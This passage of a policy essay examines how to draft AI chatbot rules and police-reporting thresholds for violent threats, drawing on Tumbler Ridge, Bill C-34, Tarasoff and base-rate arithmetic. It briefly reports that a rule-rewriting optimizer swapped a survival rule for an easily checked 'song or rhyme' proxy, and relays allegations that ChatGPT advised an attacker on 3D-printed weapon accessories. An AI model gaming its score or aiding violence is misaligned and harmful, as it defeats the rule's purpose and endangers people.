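He and colleagues also used software to redraft the rules. A small language model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording, once with each of the twelve reading instructions. The aim was to find wordings under which the twelve readings agreed. In one version, the small model proposed ten candidates per round and the software kept the best. In the other, the researchers trained the small model with rewards, mostly for agreement and partly for staying close to the original text.

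They chose the five rules on which the twelve readings differed most. These were not the same five as before. The scores below come from 5,000 conversations that the software had not used while rewriting.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | "discourage and oppose" | "not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
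| Privacy, reputation and property | "respect" | "not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | "respect the right to" | "not contain any content that violates the right to" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | "minimize overall threats" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "minimize" | "prioritize actions that reduce" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

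In the top three rows, the revision replaced a duty to act with a ban. This fits the pancake explanation, because a recipe doesn't oppose torture, but nobody would say it promotes torture. The revised rule is also weaker, since a chatbot could now describe torture with complete indifference and still comply.

Seven people checked whether the revisions had kept the original meaning. Most of the trained model's revisions passed, including all those in the table. The method without the reward for staying close to the text failed. It had turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers could easily check whether a response met this requirement, but it has little to do with humanity's survival.

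### When agreement misleads

The song is an extreme case of a general problem. The quickest way to make a rule consistent is to replace what the legislature cares about with something easy to spot. The software could not detect the substitution because its score rewarded agreement. People caught the error by comparing the new text with the old.

Low entropy can also mean that the test was too easy. Unlike kappa, entropy isn't corrected for chance agreement. Suppose that only one conversation in 100 mentions violence, and that five judges split 3–2 on each of those but agree on all the others. Their average entropy would be less than 0.01, even though the definition had failed in every case that mattered. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a rule against threats and aggression was among the steadiest of the 56 under the different reading instructions. That may be because the rule is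 clear, or because chatbots rarely threaten people. A test of a threat definition needs plenty of borderline messages.

Another weakness is that a single model scored the rewritten rules. The twelve reading instructions were meant to stand for twelve reasonable readers, but the same model followed all of them. Consistency within one model can be misleading. The equality rule was the steadiest of all 56 rules when one model applied it under different instructions, but it was one of the two most disputed when five models applied it. He and colleagues didn't test the rewritten rules on a panel of different models, which might also disagree about them. Even the five-model panel had limited variety, since four of its members came from two companies.

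Different models can also share a mistake. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models with human experts at judging replies to hateful posts. The models OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3 agreed with each other on how coherent the replies were at a kappa of 0.764, while OLMo 2 agreed with the experts at only 0.214. The models also agreed with one another on whether the replies were suitable, but hardly at all with the experts. The study concerned the quality of replies, not the law, but a legislature that relied on a panel of models could similarly see high agreement and conclude that its definition was clear, when the models had all learned the same wrong idea of a threat.

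Unlike a court, a panel of models also can't hear witnesses. If five models agree that a message conveys a real possibility of violence, their agreement is a prediction of how somebody might read it. It doesn't establish how a reasonable recipient who knew the sender would read it, and the models have no evidence of what the sender was aware of.

The best protection is to write an answer key before testing a draft definition. The key should record the answers the drafters want for a few hundred messages, including decided cases such as *Watts* and plenty of innocent messages that look alarming. The drafters can then measure how often readers agree with one another and, separately, how often they agree with the key. Diver proposed both measurements in 1983. The drafters should also set aside some messages until the wording is final, to check that the definition works on more than the examples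 they used to write it.

Sometimes the drafters can't agree on the answer key. If half of them want a chatbot to end the conversation when a teenager writes a revenge fantasy about a named classmate, and the other half want it to keep talking, they haven't yet decided what the law is for, and neither more careful wording nor a model will settle that.

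## Setting the threshold for reporting a threat to the police

A rule on reporting users to the police needs a higher threshold than a rule on interrupting their chats, because a mistaken report may bring officers to a novelist's door, while a mistaken interruption wastes a few minutes of her time. But if the threshold is too high, a company can read a killer's messages and follow its own policy correctly without telling anyone. Canadians have argued about where to set the threshold since 10 February 2026, when a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

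### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system repeatedly flagged a ChatGPT account whose user was writing scenarios of gun violence, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's memo *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) recounts that roughly a dozen employees knew about the account and some wanted to contact the police. The company's leaders decided that the conversations didn't meet its threshold for a referral, and OpenAI banned the account without contacting the police.

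The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users had missed. The company found it only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police already knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized guns from the household, and the guns' lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have influenced a decision about the guns if it had arrived in time, but nobody can say it would have prevented the attack.

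Federal ministers told OpenAI to change its practices quickly or face legislation, The Logic reported. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police (quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*). British Columbia announced in September that it was suing OpenAI in California over this failure (Rossland Telegraph, *Attorney General’s statement on B.C. filing legal action against OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI*, 2026).

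*Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes later allegations, from a November media report, that ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and engaged in graphic violent fantasies. If they are right, the problem includes ChatGPT's own responses as well as the company's failure to call the police.

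### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to the letter, OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a means or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary added that, under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today.

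The letter also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, local crisis referrals, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Detecting returning users matters because a ban alone is a poor response to a dangerous person. The company can no longer see what the user writes, the user gets no help, and the police don't learn of the threat.

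OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company decides whether to notify the police. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They escalate the most worrying cases to investigators, who assess the risk with "structured criteria". If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The policy doesn't set out the criteria, so an outsider can't check whether the Tumbler Ridge account would now meet them.

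OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no count of arrests or charges. The total does not show whether the referral process was careful.

### "Credible"

OpenAI's description of its threshold changed between the two decisions, from *planning* in June 2025 to *risk* in April 2026. Reviewers can look for evidence of planning in a transcript, such as a route, a weapon or a date. To judge risk, they have to make a prediction about a person, and two reviewers who agree on every fact can still disagree about that prediction. The new wording covers more dangerous people than the old, but reviewers will probably apply it less consistently.

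A threat can be called "credible" because the user seems sincere or because the user seems able to carry it out. Evidence of sincerity includes repetition, a grievance against a real person and the absence of any sign of fiction. Evidence of ability includes access to a weapon and knowledge of where the target will be. A chat log may contain both kinds, but the strongest evidence is often elsewhere. The police in British Columbia knew about the hospital stays and the guns, and OpenAI's reviewers knew about the scenarios, but neither group had all the evidence. A company that must be sure a threat is credible before reporting it will sometimes wait for facts that only the police have.

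A rule that requires a stated intention tends to exclude people who express themselves indirectly. A user who writes ten stories about a school shooting has stated no intention, and most people who write such stories will never hurt anyone. If drafters want reviewers to consider fiction, they should name what would make it worrying, such as a real school, a real classmate or a question about buying ammunition.

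### "Imminent"

An ordinary reader takes "imminent" to mean "about to happen". On that reading, OpenAI could not have reported the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 even if it had known the attack was coming, because the attack was more than seven months away. The word excludes the cases in which the police have the most time to act. It serves a purpose in *Brandenburg*, where it protects talk of acting at some later date, but that case concerned punishing a speaker, and a police visit requires less justification than a prison sentence.

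OpenAI kept the word "imminent" but loosened the evidence required for it. The letter refers to cases where "there may be potential risk of imminent violence", in which "may", "potential" and "risk" each qualify the danger. If an attack seven months away can now count as imminent, the word no longer refers mainly to time.

Canadian law judges whether a threat is imminent more by its urgency and the speaker's resolve than by how soon it would be carried out. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered when public safety overrides a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. An accused man had described to a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer a detailed plan to kidnap and kill sex workers in Vancouver. The court looked for a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, a danger of death or serious bodily harm, and imminence. It said that a prisoner's vow to kill someone on his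 release three years later could be imminent if it was detailed and intense enough to convince a reasonable bystander that he would do it. A remark made in a passing fit of anger usually would not be. An engineer who looks up "imminent" in a dictionary won't learn that the legal test works this way.

A Florida case fits every reading of "threat". A man who stalked his ex-girlfriend by text had told ChatGPT that he would kill her before the end of the month and had described the places she often went, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges in return for eight years' probation and no prison. Cases with a target, a place and a deadline are easy to refer to the police, but a threshold based on them will miss users who leave out those details.

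### "Serious bodily harm"

This term is the easiest of the three to apply to a chat, because it describes the act the user has in mind, not the chance that it will happen. Words like "shoot", "stab" and "poison" are usually enough to show that it applies. The term doesn't cover a plan to burn down an empty building or to ruin somebody financially.

In *R. v. McCraw* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada held that "serious bodily harm" includes psychological injury that substantially interferes with a person's health or well-being. A user who plans a campaign of harassment could therefore intend serious bodily harm without planning to touch anyone. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) gives OpenAI's threshold as a risk of "serious physical harm", which is narrower. A drafter who wants police reports only for physical violence should write "physical"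 into the definition.

### Therapists and the duty to protect

People often compare chatbot companies with therapists, who must sometimes break a patient's confidence. The leading American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which California's Supreme Court decided in 1976. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

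The court held that a therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies to a therapist who should have determined this under the standards of the profession. California's legislature later narrowed the rule by statute, so that a therapist can be liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

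*Tarasoff* is a strange precedent for a duty to call the police, since the psychologist did call them, but nobody warned the woman in danger. A chatbot rule that requires only a police report can fail in the same way, so a drafter should at least consider who is responsible for warning the target. The police are usually better placed to do it than a company, which may know only the target's first name.

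The comparison is also weak because a therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions, and can be judged against professional standards. KevinMD adds that a therapist's decision to report sits within wider duties of privacy, care and informed consent, which make it safe for patients to speak openly, and that none of these duties applies to a chatbot. A company also monitors millions of strangers, while a therapist might have forty patients, and this difference matters more than how the threshold is worded.

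### Permission to disclose in an emergency

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), normally requires consent before a company discloses personal information. Section 7(3)(e) makes an exception if the recipient needs the information because of an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A separate exception lets a company give information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to an offence that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit.

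The emergency exception covers a wide range of harms, including threats to "security", but it permits disclosure without requiring it. Unusually, a company that discloses information must tell the person it concerns, if that person is alive, in writing and without delay. This protects innocent users by letting them learn what the company did and complain, but it also informs suspects when detectives would prefer that they not know.

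A law that permits companies to disclose threats in an emergency can safely set a looser threshold than one that requires them to report. Companies have little reason to report doubtful cases when reporting is optional, but if they can be fined for not reporting, they have a strong reason to report every doubtful case.

| Rule | How sure | How soon | What harm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | "Credible" planning | "Imminent" | Violence | Company chooses to report |
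| OpenAI, April 2026 | "Credible" risk | "Imminent", though the user need not state a time | Harm to others | Company chooses to report |
| *Tarasoff* (1976) | Therapist determines, or should determine, that there is a serious danger | No limit | Violence to another person | Therapist must protect the victim |
| PIPEDA, section 7(3)(e) | Recipient needs the information | Emergency | Threat to life, health or security | Company may disclose |
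| Bill C-34, section 17 | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk | No limit | Death or serious bodily harm to another | Guidelines on when a company "should" notify |

### Ninety planners and a hundred thousand false alarms

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and that over a year 100 of them are really planning to kill somebody. A classifier catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 planners and about 100,000 other people:

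100 × 0.90 = 90

99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Fewer than one in a thousand of the classifier's flags is correct, even though it wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand. The base rate of users planning violence is so low that false flags far outnumber correct ones.

Suppose that employees read every flagged conversation and keep 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. The company would then report 72 planners and about 1,000 innocent users, or roughly 14 innocent users for every planner. It would miss 28 planners, ten because the classifier didn't flag them and 18 because a reviewer cleared them. At ten minutes a conversation, the review would take about 16,700 hours, or eight or nine full-time employees. A large company can easily afford that, so cost is a poor reason to skip the review.

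The company can lower the threshold by telling reviewers to refer more of the conversations they see to the police, or by setting the classifier to flag more conversations for review.

| Setting | Planners reported | Planners missed | Innocent users reported | Innocent users per planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review (keeps 50% of true flags and 0.1% of false ones) | 45 | 55 | 100 | 2 |
| Starting point (keeps 80% and 1%) | 72 | 28 | 1,000 | 14 |
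| Looser review (keeps 95% and 5%) | about 86 | about 14 | 5,000 | 58 |
| Looser classifier (catches 95% and wrongly flags 1%), with the original review | 76 | 24 | 10,000 | 132 |

Looser review finds about 14 more planners and reports 4,000 more innocent people, or roughly 300 for each extra planner. The looser classifier finds only four more planners and reports 2,250 more innocent people for each one. With these numbers, a legislature that wants more reports should change what reviewers do rather than the software. The Tumbler Ridge case also supports this conclusion, because the software flagged the account and the people who read it decided not to report it.

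The real numbers could be very different. If only ten users in 100 million were planning a killing, the starting settings would find seven of them and still report 1,000 innocent people. Reviewers may also make more mistakes as the number of flags grows, because the extra flags are less clear and the reviewers are tired. "Innocent" here means only that the user wasn't planning to kill anyone. Some of the 1,000 would be in serious distress and might benefit from a visit, preferably from someone other than an armed officer.

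A legal duty can greatly increase the number of reports. US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026. An abuse image is usually illegal whatever the sender intends, and software can recognise known images automatically, but a sentence about violence always needs interpretation. A similar duty to report violent chats would therefore produce a larger share of mistakes.

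### Laidlaw, Geist and Owen

Two weeks after the attack, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press in *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that each company sets its own policy on when to inform the police. Parliament could impose a common minimum, but she expected it wouldn't "differ very much" from the one OpenAI said it already had. She also thought the police should investigate a real concern about people's safety "even if it's not imminent". She called a law requiring companies to report every suspicion "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the reports and many of the users would have done nothing wrong.

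The arithmetic supports her on both points. Sending the police all 100,000 unreviewed flags would make the 90 that mattered hard to find. But reviewers can loosen the imminence requirement without reporting every suspicion, as long as they still require good evidence that the user means the threat.

Michael Geist objects to the monitoring that comes before any report. He wrote *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* before the government introduced Bill C-34, when ministers were considering reviving an earlier bill, C-63. That bill exempted private messages and imposed no general duty to search for harmful content. The government had added both safeguards after critics attacked a 2021 proposal for proactive monitoring and fast reports to the police. Geist argued that extending the bill to chatbots would undo those safeguards, because a company can't spot a dangerous chatbot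 conversation without analysing private ones. He saw little difference between typing something into a chatbot and putting it in a search query, a text message or an email. He instead proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

Geist is right that reporting depends on monitoring, but OpenAI was already monitoring when it found the account in June 2025. A law without reporting rules would not have made those conversations private. His comparison with email is also incomplete, because an email program doesn't answer. A chatbot that discusses violent fantasies with a user for weeks may make that user more dangerous. That is a strong reason to regulate the chatbot's replies, as Bill C-34's content definitions are meant to do, but a weaker reason to report the user.

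The memo that Owen helped to write argued for bringing chatbots into the online harms bill immediately. It cited Tumbler Ridge and the scandal of January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok generated millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. The two cases need different rules. A duty to prevent harmful output deals with Grok's images, but an OpenAI employee could not have used it to decide whether to call the police. Owen's case for public rules is strongest on the question of who decides. In June 2025 a company's leaders overruled some of their own employees, using a threshold that no legislature had approved, and the public learned of it only after the deaths. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, made a related point when he supported a single national threshold for all AI companies.

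A common standard matters because other companies now report users too. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. Without a common standard, whether the police learn of a message may depend on which chatbot the user opened.

### Proposals in the United States

The emergency exception in federal law permits technology companies to disclose messages but doesn't require them to report threats. A state that tried to require reporting would face a constitutional objection. If the government makes a company search private conversations for evidence, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment restricts warrantless government searches. The federal law on child abuse material avoids part of this problem by requiring companies to report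 what they find but not to search for it.

As filed, Florida's Senate Bill 482 for the 2026 session would have required companion chatbot services to offer parents, rather than the police, timely notice when a child expressed a desire or an intent to harm themselves or others. A desire alone is far too little to justify a call to the police. The lower threshold is easier to accept for parents because a mistaken alert leads to a conversation at home, and because a parent knows things about the child that no reviewer can see. Notifying parents fails when the parent is the intended victim or when the child was writing about violence at home, and it doesn't address threats by adults.

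Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's may already hear from OpenAI if reviewers see signs of acute distress, but they don't get access to the conversations. In April, OpenAI said that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. A drafter could make alerting such contacts a step between the crisis line and the police, for cases that worry reviewers but don't meet the threshold for a report.

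### How Bill C-34 answers

Section 51 of Bill C-34 requires a chatbot to break off and refer the user to a crisis service if the user talks of suicide, self-harm or seriously hurting someone else. The service must suit the situation, be open at that moment and let the user reach a person. Section 17 requires the Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information it should send, and how.

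Section 51 requires the classifier in the arithmetic, and section 17 describes the review. Section 12 doesn't require an operator to search proactively for harmful content, but the operator needs software that reads every message to comply with section 51. That software also produces a list of users who seemed to express an intention to kill, and section 17 concerns which of them should be reported to the RCMP.

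Section 51 applies only when users express their *own* intention, while section 17 applies to any content that suggests a risk that "an individual" will seriously hurt another. If a woman told a chatbot that her brother had bought a rifle and kept talking about his old school, section 17 would apply but section 51 wouldn't. Section 17 leaves out people who may hurt only themselves, which is sensible because police officers are rarely the best help for someone who is suicidal.

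Section 17 requires the operator to have "reasonable grounds to suspect" that there is "a risk" that a person "will" commit an act that "would" cause death or serious bodily harm. In *R. v. Chehil* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada explained that reasonable suspicion concerns possibility, while reasonable grounds to *believe* concerns probability. A reasonable suspicion of a risk is therefore a possibility of a possibility. The words "will" and "would" are much stricter, but they describe what the person might do and don't raise the level of certainty the operator needs. In the invented example, even the user whom looser review would report, with roughly a one in 60 chance of being a planner, arguably meets the test.

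The section doesn't mention imminence, the criterion that excluded the Tumbler Ridge account. The bill sets only the widest range of cases that the guidelines can cover. The Commission could narrow that range, for example to users who name a target or ask about weapons, after taking into account freedom of expression, equality and privacy, as section 18 requires.

Notifying the police would still be voluntary. Section 17 refers to when an operator "should" notify them, and section 16 gives the Commission a general power to issue guidelines and codes. The enforceable duties of chatbot operators are in sections 49 to 57, which don't mention the police. The softer wording reduces the pressure to report everybody, and it probably also makes the bill easier to defend under the Charter. The Department of Justice Canada lists protection against unreasonable search and seizure among the rights the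 bill engages. The more the state dictates what a company must hand over, the more the company looks like an agent of the state.

But section 52 may undo this choice. It requires operators to implement "any measures that are provided for by regulations" when a user expresses an intention to cause death or serious bodily harm. A regulation under that section could arguably require operators to report to the police at the lower "could cause" threshold, and penalize them for failing to do so. A court might instead find that Parliament meant section 17 to be the only provision on reporting to the police. If Parliament wants reporting to remain voluntary, it should say in section 52 that those measures don't include notifying the police.

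Following the bill's guidelines could also lead a company to break PIPEDA, the privacy law. PIPEDA lets a company disclose personal information in an emergency or when it has grounds to believe that someone is about to commit an offence, and a mere suspicion of a risk may meet neither condition. PIPEDA's exception for disclosures "required by law" wouldn't help, because guidelines don't impose a legal requirement. A clause permitting disclosures made in good faith under the guidelines would fix this, and could also set out whether and when the company must tell the user.

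### What companies would have to publish

Section 58 comes close to what Geist asked for. A chatbot operator must give the Commission a digital safety plan that includes the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. It must also report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. It must then publish the plan without the circumstances, and without other details about notifications that could prejudice an investigation.

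The words "if any" confirm that an operator may have no criteria at all. An operator can also leave confidential technical or commercial information out of the published version, and it could claim that its structured criteria fall into that category. The Commission would see the criteria, but the public might get little more than OpenAI has already posted. Parliament could prevent this by requiring every operator to have criteria and to publish a summary that includes the threshold.

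The bigger omission is cases like Tumbler Ridge, because the plan only has to count notifications that the company made, and OpenAI made none in June 2025. A drafter should also require the company to report how many conversations employees reviewed for possible referral but decided not to refer, and in how many of those a reviewer disagreed with the decision. The Commission could then examine a sample of the conversations that weren't referred. OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figures.

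The guidelines on what to send to the RCMP should specify that operators send both sides of the conversation, with enough of the earlier exchange to make the reported message understandable. The chatbot's replies could show that a message was part of a story, or that the chatbot had suggested the idea. In the Florida case, the police received only the man's messages to ChatGPT. In Brazil, a farmer spent 54 days in custody after OpenAI reported messages about killing his eight-year-old son, and his lawyer, who denies that he is guilty, complains that investigators received only his messages (Rijo, citing a report that relied on the BBC).

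The Commons committee could still make these changes when it takes up amendments in the new year. Because the government has a majority, MediaPolicy.ca expects the minister to decide which amendments succeed.

### A draft with two speeds

The following wording is invented. It separates how sure a reviewer is from how urgent the danger is, which "credible and imminent" runs together.

1. An operator must notify the police without delay if a trained reviewer has reasonable grounds to believe that a person intends to kill or seriously injure another, and that waiting for more information would put someone in danger.
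2. If the reviewer has grounds to believe in that intention but sees no such urgency, a second reviewer trained in threat assessment must read the whole conversation within 72 hours. The operator must notify the police if the second reviewer agrees.
3. Anger, violent fantasy or fiction is not enough by itself. A reviewer may consider it together with other facts, such as a real target, an attempt to get a weapon or a visit to the place described.

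The Florida man and the invented user who means to kill his brother tonight would both fall under the first paragraph. A prisoner who describes in detail whom he will kill in three years would fall under the second. A novelist would fall under neither, unless she also asked where her real neighbour parks.

The draft uses "must", so it would need to protect reviewers who make honest mistakes, or companies would report every doubtful case. It also requires belief, a stricter standard than the suspicion required by Bill C-34. Whether it would have required a report on the Tumbler Ridge account depends on what the conversations contained. If the attacker had asked about real weapons by June 2025, the second paragraph would probably have applied. If she had written only scenarios, the third would have kept the reviewers from reporting her. A legislature that wants the police to receive reports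 based on scenarios alone would have to delete that paragraph and decide how many reports on innocent users it is willing to accept.

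## What technical experts can do for legislators

Legislators can't decide how many mistaken police reports to accept unless someone tells them how many a given wording would produce. They need similar advice on most definitions in an AI rule, because software will apply those definitions and few legislators know what the software can do. Utah passed a law in 2026 without getting an answer to one simple technical question, and a federal judge blocked part of the law six months later.

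### Utah's VPN law

Since 2023 Utah has required pornography sites to check that visitors are adults. Teenagers can avoid the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which replaces their internet address with that of a computer somewhere else. Senate Bill 73, which the governor signed on 19 March 2026, tried to close this gap. According to EFF, it treats anyone physically in Utah as visiting from Utah, even if they use a VPN, and forbids the sites from explaining how to avoid the check with one.

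At a hearing in February, Representative Brady Brammer asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Calvin Musselman, how a site would know where a VPN user was. Musselman said he had discussed this with the state's consumer protection officials and didn't know the answer (UPR, *Utah VPN law faces federal lawsuit from Pornhub's parent company*, 2026), but the legislature still passed the bill.

An engineer could have explained that a site can compare a visitor's IP address with lists of known VPN addresses, but that the lists are never complete, and a match shows only that the visitor is hiding his location, not that he is in Utah. EFF warned that a site facing liability might therefore block every VPN it knew of or check the age of every visitor worldwide. Katie Haas, who runs Utah's consumer protection division, told UPR that sites could comply if they were willing, and pointed to online gambling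 in Nevada, where operators verify both age and location. The comparison is fair up to a point, but gamblers already give operators their names and payment details, which many visitors to a pornography site would rather not do.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, sued in April. On 24 September, Judge David Barlow blocked the location provisions while the case continues, because he thought Aylo was likely to win. KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* quotes his finding that the statute "now essentially imposes strict liability" for determining where users are, so a site would be liable for a mistake however careful it had been. *Court Agrees with EFF* (Alajaji, 2026) presents the ruling as a finding that the law requires something technically impossible. The judge's point about strict liability is narrower and more useful to a drafter. Sites can locate many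 of their visitors but not all, and the law made no allowance for the ones they would miss.

Musselman had told UPR that the law only required "reasonable steps". If the location provisions had contained those words, the judge's objection would have been much weaker. After the ruling, the senator accepted that lawmakers may have gone too far and said he might revise the law. In Wisconsin, critics persuaded legislators to remove a similar clause before the bill passed, which costs a state less than losing in court.

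### Help at each stage of a bill

Before anyone drafts a definition, an expert can explain what systems detect and record. A chatbot company's servers normally hold the words of a conversation, the time, the account and any classifier scores. They usually don't hold proof of the user's age or any record that would establish whether the user means what they type. Some conversations never reach a company, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one released for others to run) and use it on a home computer. A duty on companies to report threats won't cover those conversations, and legislators should know this before they promise that it will prevent a massacre.

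Outside experts also can't see everything AI companies do. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy complained in a memo that Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI executives to Ottawa to learn how the company's safety protocols worked. The Centre argued that with a regulator in place, the government would already have known. Where there is no such regulator, a committee should ask companies for their detection methods and error figures early enough for the answers to affect the bill's design.

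During drafting, experts can collect borderline messages and use a statistic such as kappa to measure how much readers disagree about whether the definition covers them.

At the committee stage, members need error rates with realistic margins of error. Suppose a company testifies that its chatbot broke off all 300 scripted conversations in which a user threatened to kill someone. A chatbot that misses 1% of threats would still pass all 300 tests about one time in 20, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level.

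To show that its system misses fewer than one threat in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a miss. To show that it misses fewer than one in a million, it would need about three million. An expert who explains this can stop a committee from writing a bill with a maximum miss rate that nobody could check. The test messages also have to differ from one another and resemble what real users write, since 3,000 variations on "I'll shoot him" test little more than that one sentence would.

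After a bill passes, someone has to turn its words into test methods. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a new chatbot law, requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but doesn't name any. It also requires them to report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. A count of 50,000 referrals could mean that a chatbot refers nearly everyone in danger, or that it shows a hotline number to anyone who mentions a bad day. To estimate how many people in danger the chatbot missed, an expert would also need a sample of the conversations that led to no referral. The test method should also require a new test whenever a company replaces its model, because the earlier results may not apply to the new one.

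### A sample of boundary cases

An expert might give a drafter the invented messages below. They test a duty to end a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure a person.

| Message to the chatbot | What the drafter has to decide |
|---|---|
| "If he touches my daughter again, I'll put him in hospital." | Whether a conditional intention counts |
| "I'm not giving Mum her insulin tonight." | Whether the duty covers harm done by failing to act |
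| "Tonight I finally murder Kyle. He's been raiding my base all week." | How much evidence of a video game is enough |
| "For two years I planned how I'd kill my stepfather." | Whether a past intention counts |
| "My client says he'll shoot the judge. Am I allowed to tell anyone?" | Whether somebody else's intention counts, and whether cutting off the lawyer would make anyone safer |
| "Put this into Spanish: I will kill you on Friday." | Whether to treat a request for translation as quoting a threat or preparing one |
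| "We attack the farmhouse at dawn. How do I keep my men calm?" | Whether fighting in a war counts, and how the software could know that there is one |

The expert should leave the answers to the drafter. A legislature might reasonably limit the duty to violence and handle neglect elsewhere, even though it may seem obvious that the insulin message should count.

Each case is more useful when paired with a version that changes one fact. For the translation request, the second version could be "My ex sent me this. Put it into English: I will kill you on Friday." If readers applying the draft treat both versions the same way, the draft doesn't account for who is threatening whom. A drafter could read fifty such pairs in an afternoon and would probably revise the text along the way.

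### Official channels of advice

Congress once had its own office for technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, half from each party, according to the Congressional Research Service (1972), and a committee chairman could request a study for himself or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. OTA published its reports. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Supporters of a ban relied on that finding, and in 1988 Congress prohibited most private employers from using the machines on job applicants. Lie detectors used for screening have the same base-rate problem as threat classifiers.

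The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995, after a new Republican majority ended its funding. Senate Republicans had argued that the Congressional Research Service could take over many of its duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. The paper also notes that critics were repeating objections made before the office existed. The critics had a point about speed, since some studies took two years. If a study of chatbots took that long, the models it described would be out of use by the time it was published.

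The replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) grew slowly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, or about one a year across all of technology, according to Sargent (2020) in *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 2019 GAO opened a science and technology office and planned to increase its analysts from 49 to 140. The Congressional Research Service notes that an outside study recommended strengthening both GAO and the research service and adding a science adviser for Congress, but didn't evaluate bringing back OTA. GAO chooses its own analysts and publishes most of their assessments.

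Fellowships place scientists in congressional offices. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one since 1973, and TechCongress, a newer programme, places technologists. The sponsoring organisation selects the candidates, and a member of Congress decides whom to take. Fellows give private advice and draft text under the member's name. Outsiders can rarely trace a clause to a fellow, so it matters who funds the fellowships. In 2023 critics objected that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress while promoting its own view of which AI risks mattered most.

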